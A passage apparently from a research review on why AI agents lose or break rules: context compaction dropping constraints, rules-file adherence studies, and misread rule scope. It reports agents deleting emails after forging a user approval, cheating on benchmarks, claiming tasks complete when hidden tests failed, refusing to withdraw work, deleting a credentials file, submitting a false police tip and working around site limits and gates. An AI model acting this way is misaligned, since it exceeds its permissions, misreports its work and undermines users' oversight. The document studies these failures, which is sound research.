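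A rule is also more likely to be lost when it appears early or the history is long. In the main test, the rule appeared once, in the first message of a history of at least 100,000 tokens. With gpt-oss-120b and the OpenClaw prompt, 36% of rules in that position survived in tool-use histories, compared with 80% when the rule was in the user's last message. In histories of only 10,000 tokens, the better summarisers kept about 90% of rules. People in real sessions give instructions throughout, so many of their rules are closer to the end.

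The two studies also cover different kinds of constraints. More than a third of those in SWE-chat were feature requests, which summaries rarely lose, while Wang and colleagues tested only rules separate from the task's goal. It is fairer to compare the 63% or 64% retained for exclusions and working instructions in SWE-chat with the 50% for GPT-5.4-mini. Real wording does not explain the remaining gap, because the open-weight models also lost most of the constraints from GitHub issues. The SWE-chat figures are probably the better guide for someone using a strong commercial model, and they imply that about one prohibition in three is lost at a compaction.

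### What an agent does once the rule is gone

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave seven models a rule and later a request that conflicted with it. In one scenario, the rule forbids email to anyone outside the company, and the user asks the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer. With their rule in context, the models broke it in none of the 189 trials. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of trials. GLM-5.1 never did, while DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5 did so in 59%. When the models had never received a rule, they took the forbidden action in 47% of trials, so the compaction cancelled nearly two thirds of the rule's effect.

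Chen edited the summary to check whether the missing text was the cause. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of trials when the summary omitted it and in none when the same summary included it. The model also followed the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, so context length is unlikely to explain the failures in this test.

In a further experiment, one model wrote the compaction summary and another acted on it, with 15 trials for each pair. The table shows the share of trials in which the acting model broke the rule.

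| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen's results indicate that both the summariser and the agent affect how often the rule is broken, though Chen attributes the failure to the summariser alone. Every agent did well with GLM's summaries, but with DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule almost three times as often as Claude. GLM's summaries also don't prevent failures in every harness. When Chen used the summary component of LangMem, an open-source library, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 70% of 20 trials.

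The effect of compaction depended on where the rule appeared. Compaction increased violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output. It did not increase violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the harness leaves intact. A rule such as "always confirm with me first" is therefore much safer in the system prompt than in the chat.

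After compaction, violations rose by 50 points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email, but by only 6 points for general safety norms. The models still refused to disclose a customer's social security number because their training had taught them to refuse, whereas a $100 spending limit exists only in the context. A developer who tests an agent with obviously dangerous requests could therefore wrongly conclude that compaction is harmless.

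Chen deliberately made the summaries very short and followed each compaction with a forbidden request, so the results don't estimate how often deployed agents fail. When summaries were limited to 300 words, 88% of the rules survived and the models broke them in 7% of trials. At 15 words, 23% survived and violations reached 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which rose to 78% after four rounds.

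*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result with different simulated tasks and five models, four of which Chen had not tested. Agents never crossed a limit when the summary stated it, but did so in 87% of trials when the researchers left it out, even though a permitted way to finish the task was available. Because the researchers removed the limits themselves, the 87% measures how often agents cross a limit that is missing from the summary, not how often summaries lose one.

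The link between losing a rule and breaking it is much weaker when nothing prompts the agent to break the rule. On ProgramBench, Salle and colleagues found that in 10 of the 12 cheating runs by Claude Opus 4.6, the cheating began before the first compaction, so a lost rule could not have caused it. The same was true of only one of 11 cheating runs by GPT-5.4 and none of 10 by GPT-5.3-Codex. The two GPT models mostly cheated after a summary had dropped the relevant rule, but this is weak evidence that losing the rule caused the cheating, because their summaries drop most rules at almost every compaction.

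A more direct comparison excluded runs in which the agent had already cheated before its first compaction. Between one compaction and the next, agents in the remaining runs broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept. In SWE-chat, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). Agents broke dropped rules more often in both comparisons, as expected, but either difference could be due to chance. Losing a rule is dangerous mainly when the next steps give the agent a reason to do what the rule forbade, as they did in the inbox.

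### Instructions that nobody gave

A summary can also mislead the agent by adding things that weren't in the history. When a summariser is prompted for decisions and next steps, it reasons about the task and lists its conclusions alongside the facts. Once the history is gone, the agent cannot tell which entries came from a tool or a user and which came from the summariser.

Min and Chen analysed 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with OpenClaw's prompt while acting as an agent in simulated apps. Another model judged whether each entry had a source in the tools' outputs or the previous summary. Only 3.4% of exact identifiers, such as file paths, were judged to have no source, compared with 67.7% of open to-dos. The to-do figure overstates how much the summariser invented, because the judge tended to reject entries too readily and the user's instruction did not count as a source. A to-do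 that correctly restated the request could therefore fail.

Even a small change in wording could cause a failure. One user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log records each habit as yes or no, so the agent should have changed the meditation entry to "no". The summary recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line. In another task, the user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary recorded only a to-do to send the list of films, and the agent sent every title in the user's notes, including ones the friend had not asked for.

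The researchers traced 35 failed runs back to the action responsible, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out a specific entry in its summary. This is limited evidence against the summaries, because an agent is supposed to follow its summary and presumably does so in successful runs too. Entries without a source were also correct about as often as the others (90.6% against 92.2%), and nine of the 35 failures came from variants of a single task. The examples do show that an agent can follow a reworded instruction instead of the original, even when the original is still in the context, as it was in these tests.

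A summary can also lose a limit on what the agent should do. In a coding run that Chen and colleagues describe, the task was to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. The summary said to remove the function from everywhere, so the agent did, and the code broke. To the user, this would look like an agent ignoring a plain instruction.

Summaries sometimes contain invented permissions as well. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) compared summaries by two small open-weight models with a record of what each agent was allowed to do. In the fresh test runs, 1.2% and 2.4% of the summaries contained a restriction that did not exist, and 0.1% and 1.3% listed an approval the agent did not have. These are minimum figures, because readers checked only summaries that a simple program had flagged. In one case, a colleague had approved renaming something and then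 withdrawn the approval, but the summary still listed it as approved. When Chu replaced such sentences with neutral filler, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48.

Larger models do this too, at least in training. Chu relays an OpenAI report of a model following restrictions it had invented in an earlier summary. In another report, OpenAI found summaries that contained instructions to hide failures or make up missing data. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's training summaries for this and 0.27% of another's, and says better grading lowered the rate in later runs.

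### Keeping rules outside the summary

Telling the summariser more firmly to preserve rules helps, but not enough. When Wang and colleagues added an explicit instruction to keep every lasting constraint, the survival rate of constraints in chat histories rose from 1% to 25% with one model and from 3% to 38% with another. It is more reliable to store the rules separately and have the harness add them to the context after each compaction, because the rules then no longer depend on the summariser.

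In a method Chen calls pinning, the harness copies the exact text of each rule into a protected store and reinserts it after every compaction. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule in the main trials. The pinned text took about 47 tokens. In a separate test, agents still completed 99% of the permitted requests, so they had not become overcautious. Adding 15 irrelevant rules to the store caused no violations. Putting the rule in the system prompt worked equally well, but users of a finished product often can't edit that prompt.

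Pinning requires identifying the rules first. Wang and colleagues automated this with a small language model that reads each user message as it arrives, picks out instructions meant to last and adds them to a list. The harness attaches the list to every summary. Between 90% and 95% of the rules survived in the three kinds of history they tested. Accuracy rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96% on two-choice questions about what the agent should do, where guessing would score 50%.

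Placing a rule at the end of the context seems to help. In a smaller test with real tool calls, the agent followed the rule 73% of the time when it had the full history, with the rule in the first message. With only a summary, it followed the rule 32% of the time, barely more than the 28% when nobody had given it the rule. When the researchers placed the rule after the summary, compliance was 99.7%. A compaction that restores the rules can therefore make the agent more likely to follow them than if it had kept the full history.

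Automatic extraction performed worst on rules about what the agent may do, such as those that protect an inbox, and missed about 12% of them. It reads only the user's messages, so it won't find a rule in a document or a tool's output. It also can't pin a limit that the user assumes but never states. The procedure adds new rules and filters out duplicates, but it doesn't specify how to handle a rule the user later withdraws. If "don't delete anything until I confirm" stays on the list after the user has confirmed, the agent receives two conflicting instructions.

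Rules that already exist in a file are simpler to preserve. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends reloading standing rules from their source after every summary, as Claude Code does with the main rules file. For instructions typed in the chat, a harness can keep the user's exact words up to a size limit, though one very long paste may use up the whole limit. It can also require the summary to quote constraints exactly under a fixed heading, which prevents rewording but still relies on the summariser to find them.

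Invented plans need a different fix, which can interfere with this one. Min and Chen delete any entry in a summary that has no source in the tools' outputs or the previous summary. On the simulated apps, the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved in all three attempts rose from 64.3% to 73.2%, and three other settings gained between 2 and 7 points. But the filter once deleted a correct note about who should receive a text message, and another model, MiniMax-M3, then failed the task in two of three runs. In these tests the user's instruction always stayed in the context, so the agent could usually look it up again. In a conversation like Yue's, where the original message is gone, the filter could remove the last copy of the rule unless it also counted the user's messages as a source.

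Restoring a rule does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. In Chen's main trials, no model broke a pinned rule, but the agent had to make only one decision about one request. In the inbox experiment, the agent had hundreds of emails left to process and a summary that might already describe the job as deleting them. Even when the rule was repeated once after the compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13% of sessions. In one of them, it wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked the user to confirm but called the delete tool in the same step, eventually removing eight emails.

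## How reliably do agents follow rules that are still in front of them?

In 2026, several groups measured how often coding agents follow written rules, and most of their averages for commercial models fall between 55% and 85%. Compliance varied widely by rule, model and task. Nearly all the rules concern routine matters such as comments, tests and commit messages, so the figures are a poor guide to how often an agent would break a ban on deleting data.

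### What agents' commits show

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared rules files with the work agents did under them. The researchers collected 621 distinct versions of rules files from public GitHub projects and matched them to 6,541 commits by agents in 268 repositories, to check each commit against the version in force at the time. The agents were GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The data show which product made each commit, but not which model it used.

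To check thousands of rules, the researchers turned them into small programs. A language model first extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files. The researchers kept the 6,552 that were explicit, asked for a concrete action and left a trace in the project's files. "Run the linter" leaves no such trace, because nothing in a commit shows whether the agent ran it. For each remaining rule, a second model wrote ten checking scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, each pair with one commit that obeyed the rule and one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and another script gave largely the same results. This produced scripts for 4,123 rules, of which 2,053 applied to at least one real commit.

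On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied, but few rules were near that average. For 54.4% of the rules, agents complied in every commit checked. For 37.3% they complied in none, and for the other 8.3% they complied in some.

Part of this pattern arises because many rules applied to very few commits. The median rule applied to only three, and about a quarter applied to just one, so their result had to be 0% or 100%. But small samples can't explain all of it. If agents had a 60% chance of following each rule at each commit, independently of the others, 28% of rules with three commits would be always followed or always broken (0.6³ + 0.4³), as would about 9% of rules with five. Among the 819 rules with at least five commits, the actual share was 86.2%. Commits in the same project are not independent, so this calculation exaggerates the contrast, but the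 gap is very large.

Faulty scripts are a more serious problem. One of the researchers inspected 94 accepted scripts and found that 27 did not implement their rule correctly. The most common fault was to treat an example in the rules file, such as a particular filename, as a requirement. Such a script fails every commit that obeys the rule another way. Many scripts also reported a pass when they found nothing to check. Voria and colleagues screened out commits that touched no file of the relevant type, but this does not remove a commit that changes an unrelated file of the same type.

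Both faults tend to repeat from one commit to the next, so they probably inflate the "always" and "never" groups and shrink the group in between. The researchers call their figure for broken rules a minimum because some scripts are too lenient, but they acknowledge that the overly strict scripts raise the figure and that they cannot quantify the net effect. The split between rules is probably real, but 37.3% is a shaky estimate of the share of rules that agents never follow.

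Agents followed rules about how to write the code more often (63.6% of the time) than rules about testing (49.2%), and the difference remained when the researchers excluded rules with few commits. Copilot averaged 66%, compared with 52% for Claude Code and 51% for Codex, but this is not a fair ranking because each product's users had written different rules.

If agents either always or never follow a given rule, it is better to check every rule once or twice than to check a few repeatedly, because one or two relevant commits are usually enough to show whether agents follow a rule. A reviewer who checks the same three rules from a 20-rule file on every commit knows almost nothing about the other 17, even if those three pass for months. At the study's rate, agents would never follow about six of those 17.

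### Would the agent have done it anyway?

Voria and colleagues did not observe what the agents would have done without the rules, so an agent that already names its functions in the project's style is counted as following the naming rule even if the rule changed nothing.

Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* that this happens often. They took 823 rules from the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects and built an automatic check for each, though many only approximate the rule. One project, for example, limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters. They then ran agents on 500 real issues, using GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each in two harnesses.

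In one condition, the agents received the address of the documentation and an instruction to consult it. They retrieved rule text in only 12.6% of runs, yet complied with about 57% of the rules that applied. The paper's headline figure, that agents violate 43.1% of project rules, comes from this condition, so it mostly describes agents that had not read the rules. In the other condition, the researchers put the rules in a local file, which the agents opened in 91.6% of runs. Compliance rose by less than 9 points on average and ranged from 57% to 71%, depending on the model and harness. The lowest score came from Kimi K2.5 in a harness where it opened the file in only 43% of runs, so that score partly reflects rules it had not read.

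Most of the compliance was therefore the agents' default behaviour. Supplying the file barely changed compliance with programming style rules, which was already 84% without it. For commit conventions, it raised compliance from about 62% to 89%. These conventions are easy to follow but hard to guess. For instance, Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask forbids one.

In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) distinguished rules that go against an agent's default behaviour from other rules. They identified these by running tasks on nine models with the rule removed, and used existing labels or their own judgement where that evidence was lacking. They then tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Chinese models, on 60 coding tasks. Overall adherence ranged from 72.1% for StepFun 3.5 to 85.9% for Opus 4.7. Every model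 did worse on rules that went against its default, by 5.8 points on average.

The 5.8 points understate the difference, because the overall score includes the rules that go against the default. Calculated from the study's counts, adherence was about 72% for those rules and about 84% for all the others. The exact levels are uncertain, since a language model judged most of the results and a different judge agreed with it on only 62% of a small sample. But every model also did worse on these rules in the cases that simple programs judged, by an average of 13 points.

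The lower figure is the relevant one for repeated mistakes. Developers add a rule after a failure because the agent did something else without it, so the rule nearly always goes against the agent's default.

### Does the length or layout of a rules file matter?

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested a rule that no agent would follow by default. The rule was to begin every function the agent wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Without a rules file, agents wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions. With one, they wrote it in about two thirds of functions in the reference setup.

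McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, changing the file around the rule. Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and some used Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The table shows the results for Sonnet 4.6 on the main test project.

| What changed | Versions tested | Functions with the comment |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Line 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
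| Number of files | One, two, four | 68%, 68%, 62% |
| A contradicting rule in a second file | Absent, present | 64%, 64% |

None of these changes had a detectable effect. The evidence for no effect is strongest for length and the contradicting rule, where a Bayesian analysis favoured it over the alternative by about 10 to 1 and 19 to 1, respectively. For position and the number of files, McMillan detected no effect, but one of up to about 6 points remains possible.

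These results conflict with common advice. One guide that McMillan cites recommends fewer than about 300 lines, and Anthropic's documentation advises users to keep CLAUDE.md short. The median file in the commit study had 110 lines, well inside the range McMillan tested. If an agent ignores a rule in a 250-line file, cutting the file to 100 lines probably won't solve the problem alone. But McMillan tested only one simple rule, and some real files are much longer than 500 lines. Cost is another reason to be brief. Voria and colleagues cite an experiment in which rules files raised the cost of a task by about 20%.

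How often Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule depended much more on the task than on the file. It added the comment to 84% of functions when it built a button and to 45% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. On a new analytics page, which had about as many functions as the sidebar task, the rate was 71%. Only the sidebar task mainly involved changing existing code, so the experiment cannot show whether that caused the lower rate.

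### How adherence changes as the agent works

The largest trend McMillan found was within sessions. With each additional function the agent wrote, the odds that it included the comment fell by about 5.6% on average. Odds are the probability of following the rule divided by the probability of breaking it. If adherence starts at 95%, the odds are 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. If the trend were constant, ten more functions would reduce them to

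19 × 0.944^10 ≈ 10.7

which corresponds to adherence of 10.7 / 11.7, or about 91%. The same trend costs more from a lower starting point. An agent that starts at 65%, closer to what McMillan measured, would fall to about 51%.

The trend varied by task. The odds fell by about 17% per function on the analytics page but showed no overall decline when the agent built a login system. In sessions with at least one omission, the median first omission came at the fourth function. After that, the agent still included the comment 55% of the time.

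McMillan had not planned to test for this trend, so it needs replication. Later functions can also differ in kind from earlier ones. On the analytics page, adherence fell from 98% to 14% in component files but stayed high in page and layout files.

The sessions also suggest another reason for the extremes in the commit study. Sonnet 4.6 included the comment in about 63% of functions, but 66% of its sessions contained at least one omission. A script that requires every function in a commit to comply would fail most of those sessions. So some rules that agents appear never to follow may be ones they follow in most places.

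### The same rule in four wordings

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) used almost the same rule to test the effect of wording. They added it as the last line of real rules files and gave agents 86 Python tasks. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 ran in Claude Code, while the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-Next ran in the qwen-code harness. A session counted as a success only if every function had the required comment.

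| Wording | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| "Add the comment…" | 78% | 72% | 7% | 1% |
| The same, with a reason | 77% | 49% | 20% | 1% |
| "If you add or modify a Python function, add…" | 64% | 36% | 1% | 0% |
| "Never add or modify a Python function without…" | 71% | 17% | 0% | 0% |

The "if" version did worse than both direct versions with every model that followed the rule often enough to compare. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a condition gives the agent an extra judgement to make. They tested only one sentence of each type, so the difference could also come from the particular sentences they chose. Giving a reason helped gpt-oss-120b and hurt Sonnet 5, so wording tuned for one model may hurt another.

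These percentages are lower than they would be if the researchers had counted functions instead of sessions. An agent that remembers the comment for 92% of functions would succeed in only 78% of sessions with three functions (0.92³). Even so, the open-weight models almost always failed. They ran only in qwen-code, so the harness could have contributed to the failures. A model that scores low here can still follow other rules. In the inbox experiment, gpt-oss-120b obeyed "don't act until I tell you to" in every run until compaction.

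A more capable model also doesn't always follow rules better. Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5 with all four wordings, but in McMillan's matched comparison, Opus 4.6 reached 55% and Sonnet 4.6 reached 68%. Opus 4.7 reached 82%, though it ran in a newer version of Claude Code and asked a question instead of writing code in a quarter of its trials. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are the newest Claude models in these studies, and Anthropic has since released others, so developers have reason to retest their rules when they change models.

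### Why an agent might miss a rule it can see

One proposed cause is competition for attention. To produce each token, a language model gives every earlier token a weight. It does this many times in parallel, and each set of weights adds up to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule has 20 tokens and each gets 50 times the weight of an ordinary token. The rule then gets about 9% of the total weight among 10,000 other tokens, and about 1% among 100,000. The share need not shrink this much, because a model can learn during training to give relevant tokens more weight.

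Older experiments on long contexts support the idea. McMillan recounts the best known, by Liu and colleagues, in which models answered questions more accurately when the relevant passage was near the start or end of the context than when it was in the middle. Those models are several generations old. McMillan found no such pattern within a 250-line file, but a file that long fills only a small part of a modern context window.

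More recent evidence for the effect is indirect. In compaction experiments by Wang and colleagues, an agent followed a rule more often when the rule came after a summary than when it was in the first message of a long history. That fits the theory, but the summarized context was also much shorter.

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) added about 10,000 tokens of definitions for cloud-computing tools to a conversation about a server fault. The share of trials with a broken rule rose by 13 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7 for Llama 3.3 70B. Definitions of similar length with unrelated content produced 38% of that increase in Gemini and none in Llama. If attention is the cause, relevant-looking text seems to draw more of it away from a rule than length alone does. Gamage inferred this mechanism from the models'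 behaviour and did not measure attention.

An agent with a long list of rules will often break at least one, even if it follows each rule as reliably as it would alone. If an agent follows each of 20 rules 95% of the time, independently, it follows all 20 in only 36% of runs (0.95^20). In the experiments by Dang and colleagues, about 23 rules applied to a typical run, and agents that had the rules file broke an average of 6.6 rules per run in the runs where their code worked.

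It is less clear whether each new rule also makes the agent worse at following the others. Huang and colleagues gave agents 25 to 35 rules in every task but did not vary the number. McMillan varied the amount of text around one rule and found no loss in adherence, but cites older benchmarks in which adherence fell as instructions became more complex.

A third theory is that "do not" rules fade faster than "do" rules. Gamage gave models three requirements and five prohibitions, all about the format of their replies, and checked compliance at different points in a conversation. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at the fifth exchange but only 20% at the twenty-fifth, though it included a required incident number every time. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the ban fell from 60% to 10%.

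But most of the evidence comes from that one ban. All four models with detailed results obeyed the bans on the word "however" and on the first person at least 90% of the time, regardless of the conversation's length. Qwen 3.5 followed a requirement to end each reply with an audit tag in less than half of the trials, while Gemma 4 hardly broke any rule. The final request was also for a detailed incident report, where bullet points are natural.

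Gamage raises another possible explanation, which the experiment could not rule out, that models tend to imitate their own earlier replies. Each reply that includes the incident number is an example of following that rule, but a reply that obeys the ban on bullet points contains no visible example of doing so. Once the model uses bullet points, that reply becomes an example of breaking the ban.

Huang and colleagues found that agents were not, in general, worse at following prohibitions. Agents failed to follow rules that forbid or limit something 20.8% of the time, compared with 23.8% for rules that demand an action or a minimum. The study did not track failure rates over the course of a session, so agents may still follow some prohibitions less reliably as a session goes on. Sonnet 5's poor result on "Never add or modify…" is not evidence that prohibitions are harder to follow, because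 that rule requires the same action as the other three.

### Rules about AI contributions

Many open-source projects now have rules about contributions made with AI. Some ban such contributions, while others require the contributor to disclose the use of AI or run certain checks. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents obey these rules, using 106 issues from 49 projects. They tested Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and OpenCode, an open-source harness, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

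On their own, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, so most of these failures happened because the rule never reached the context. Yang and colleagues then quoted the exact rule in AGENTS.md. In a separate condition, they left out the quotation and let the agent finish. If it had broken the rule, they sent one message that named the rule and asked for a correction.

| Rule | How the agent received it | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
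| :-- | :-- | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| Run the required checks | Not supplied | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| | Quoted in AGENTS.md | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| | Message after a violation | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Disclose the use of AI | Not supplied | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| | Quoted in AGENTS.md | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| | Message after a violation | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Do not contribute | Not supplied | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
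| | Quoted in AGENTS.md | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| | Message after a violation | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |

The figures for the message include both runs that complied from the start and runs that the message corrected. With GPT-5.5 and the required checks, only two runs needed the message. Each percentage is based on about 25 to 30 runs, so small differences mean little.

The checks are the closest match to the developer's rule about running tests before a commit. Quoting the rule made almost no difference. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the checks in only 8% of runs with the AGENTS.md rule in its context, but it ran them in all 27 cases when a message pointed out the omission, so it was clearly able to. The message arrived just when the agent had to act and also alerted it to a mistake, so the experiment does not show whether the timing or the correction mattered.

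Disclosure improved with the quotation for three of the four agents, but some disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes attributed their work to Claude, which the researchers counted as a violation. This is why GPT-5.3-Codex reached only 55% even after the message.

Agents almost always broke bans on contributing. When AGENTS.md quoted the ban, only GPT-5.5 declined to contribute, and it did so in 3 of 30 runs. When the researchers told it afterwards to withdraw its work, it refused all 30 times. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions that add to their work but resist instructions to undo it. The user had also asked the agent to fix the issue, so obeying the ban meant abandoning the task.

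## How do agents misread the scope of a rule or choose between rules?

A rule names only some of the cases its writer has in mind, and an agent has to recognise the rest each time it acts. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages for Anthropic. Its instructions forbade steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model filled in a police tip form with an invented sighting and submitted it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The Philadelphia police say the tip went to spam. Whoever wrote the instructions would presumably have forbidden false police tips too if they had thought of them.

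A longer list would have covered this case but missed another. A general rule such as "do nothing that affects real people" would cover the tip, but the agent would then have to work out what affects real people. A rule's author can settle some of the interpretation in the wording, but the agent always has to do some of it.

### Four different errors

Suppose a user tells an agent that manages a mailbox, "Don't delete anything until I confirm." The agent can get this rule wrong in at least four ways. The examples in the table are invented.

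| Error | What the agent does | What might help |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Reads the rule too narrowly | Creates a filter that sends old newsletters to the trash, on the grounds that a filter is only a setting | Name the missing case, or state the rule's purpose |
| Reads the rule too widely | Asks for approval before discarding a draft that it wrote itself a minute ago | State an exception |
| Ranks the rule below the task | Deletes old mail to free space, because the mailbox is full and the user wants a message sent | State which instruction takes priority |
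| Treats an obstacle as a problem to solve | Finds a command that skips the mail program's confirmation box | Tell the agent to stop and report when something blocks it |

The PocketOS agent may have read its rule about git commands narrowly, since it deleted a storage volume by other means. Some agents fixed an issue in a project whose rules banned AI contributions, probably because they ranked the ban below the task.

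An agent does too little when it reads a prohibition too widely, and too much when it reads its task too widely. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an example of the second error from a benchmark by Yubin Qu and colleagues. Claude Code, asked to clean up, removed every file it found, including the only copy of a production credentials file.

Three of the four errors have the same visible result, the loss of the mail, but they differ in which condition failed. An agent that reads the rule too narrowly doesn't think it covers the case, whereas an agent that ranks the rule below the task accepts that it applies and breaks it anyway. An agent that works around an obstacle can fail in either way, because it may not recognise the obstacle as a rule.

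### One line that four agents read differently

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a 278-word rules file and found that two of its lines unintentionally conflicted. One required idempotency keys, and the other told the agent to implement exactly what each task asked.

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Charging a credit card is not idempotent by default. If the connection drops after a customer pays, the customer's app may send the request again, and the shop may charge the card twice. To prevent this, the app attaches a unique label, called an idempotency key, to the request. The server ignores a second request with the same key.

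Dhuri gave Claude Code 20 small web applications to extend, and gave Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) 12 of them. Each application had a three-step task and a set of tests that Dhuri wrote before the runs and hid from the agents. The agents worked with no rules file, with the 278-word file, or with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rules.

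Codex CLI's result came from an application whose first step was to let users issue and list API keys, which are passwords for programs.

1. The file required an idempotency key for any handler "that can be retried (webhooks, payment calls)". A handler is the code that answers a request, and a webhook is an automatic message from another service. A program can retry a request for an API key, so the words before the bracket cover it. But the bracket suggests that the author was thinking of payments and notifications.
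2. Another line told the agent what to do in doubtful cases, which was to "choose the strictest reading consistent with the task". The next sentence told it not to invent scope. The first instruction favours adding the key, and the second favours leaving it out.
3. Codex CLI made the key compulsory. Any request without one would fail.
4. It wrote its own tests, ran them, and reported that all 17 passed.
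5. The hidden tests followed the task's description, which did not mention a key, and so sent none. Only one of the three passed.
6. The next two steps built on the same code and inherited the fault.

The same thing happened elsewhere. Codex CLI lost marks in six of its 12 applications and mentioned the added requirement in its messages for all six. Its average score on the hidden tests was 99.0% without a rules file, 67.7% with the file and 100% with the neutral file, so the file's content caused the loss, not its presence. In 11 of 36 steps, the agent reported the task complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. The other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points.

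Whether Codex CLI misread the rule is debatable. Dhuri calls its strict reading defensible, and the file describes a regulated company, where strictness is normal. But the reading also had to fit the task, and a program written to the task's description could not have used the finished routes, which seems a good reason to reject the reading. However, Dhuri wrote the file, the tasks and the tests, and the tests follow the task wherever it conflicts with the file. The 31-point loss therefore measures disagreement with Dhuri's reading, magnified by small test suites in which one decision can fail most of the tests.

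Dhuri describes the other three agents as siding with the task, but their scores fit two other explanations equally well. The agents may have read the line as covering only webhooks and payments, or they may have overlooked it. The difference would matter on a real payment route, where an agent that had overlooked the line would leave out a key that the line's author certainly wanted.

A clearer line would probably have prevented the loss, for example one that limited the requirement to webhooks and payments unless the task asked for more. Such a conflict is harder to find before it causes damage. Each line was reasonable alone, and three of the four agents gave no sign of a problem. Codex CLI's own tests didn't reveal the problem either, because they relied on the same interpretation as its code.

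### What agents do when something blocks them

Dhuri also tested whether the file would keep agents away from forbidden actions, and the results settle very little. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode each met four kinds of temptation:

- a service that refused their request, next to an old route marked "do not use"
- an expired credential, next to a more powerful one and a destructive command
- an instruction planted in material that the agent had to read
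- a recommendation to install an invented software package

For the first three, a software gate blocked and logged any forbidden request. Agents attempted a forbidden request in only 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, three of them without the rules file and two with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode, and the gate blocked them all.

Five attempts are too few to show whether the file made a difference. Dhuri had set a minimum of 20 runs per condition for a verdict, but had only 15. A script error also applied the gate to every run, with or without the rules file. The gate's refusal message identified it as a gate, so an agent that was refused got a warning that an agent without the gate would not get. The search for bugs didn't show whether the file helped either. Automatic checkers flagged 31 lines of the agents' code, but all were false alarms, so there were no bugs of those kinds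 for the file to prevent.

The most encouraging result came from the service that refused requests, where the agent stopped and reported the refusal in 44 of 45 runs. It sent something to the old route in only two runs.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude looked for a way around an obstacle. They fall into four groups: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in Claude's own web tool. The published examples involved ordinary tasks such as scientific analysis and form filling. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than security incidents it had reported in July and September.

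The company calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning that the agent works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task as given. An agent can do this without deciding to break a rule. For example, Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic limits the length of the web addresses some of its tools accept, partly to block attacks. If nobody tells the agent this, it sees only a failed request and an error that doesn't explain the limit's purpose. Models are trained to solve problems of that sort, and shortening the address solves this one.

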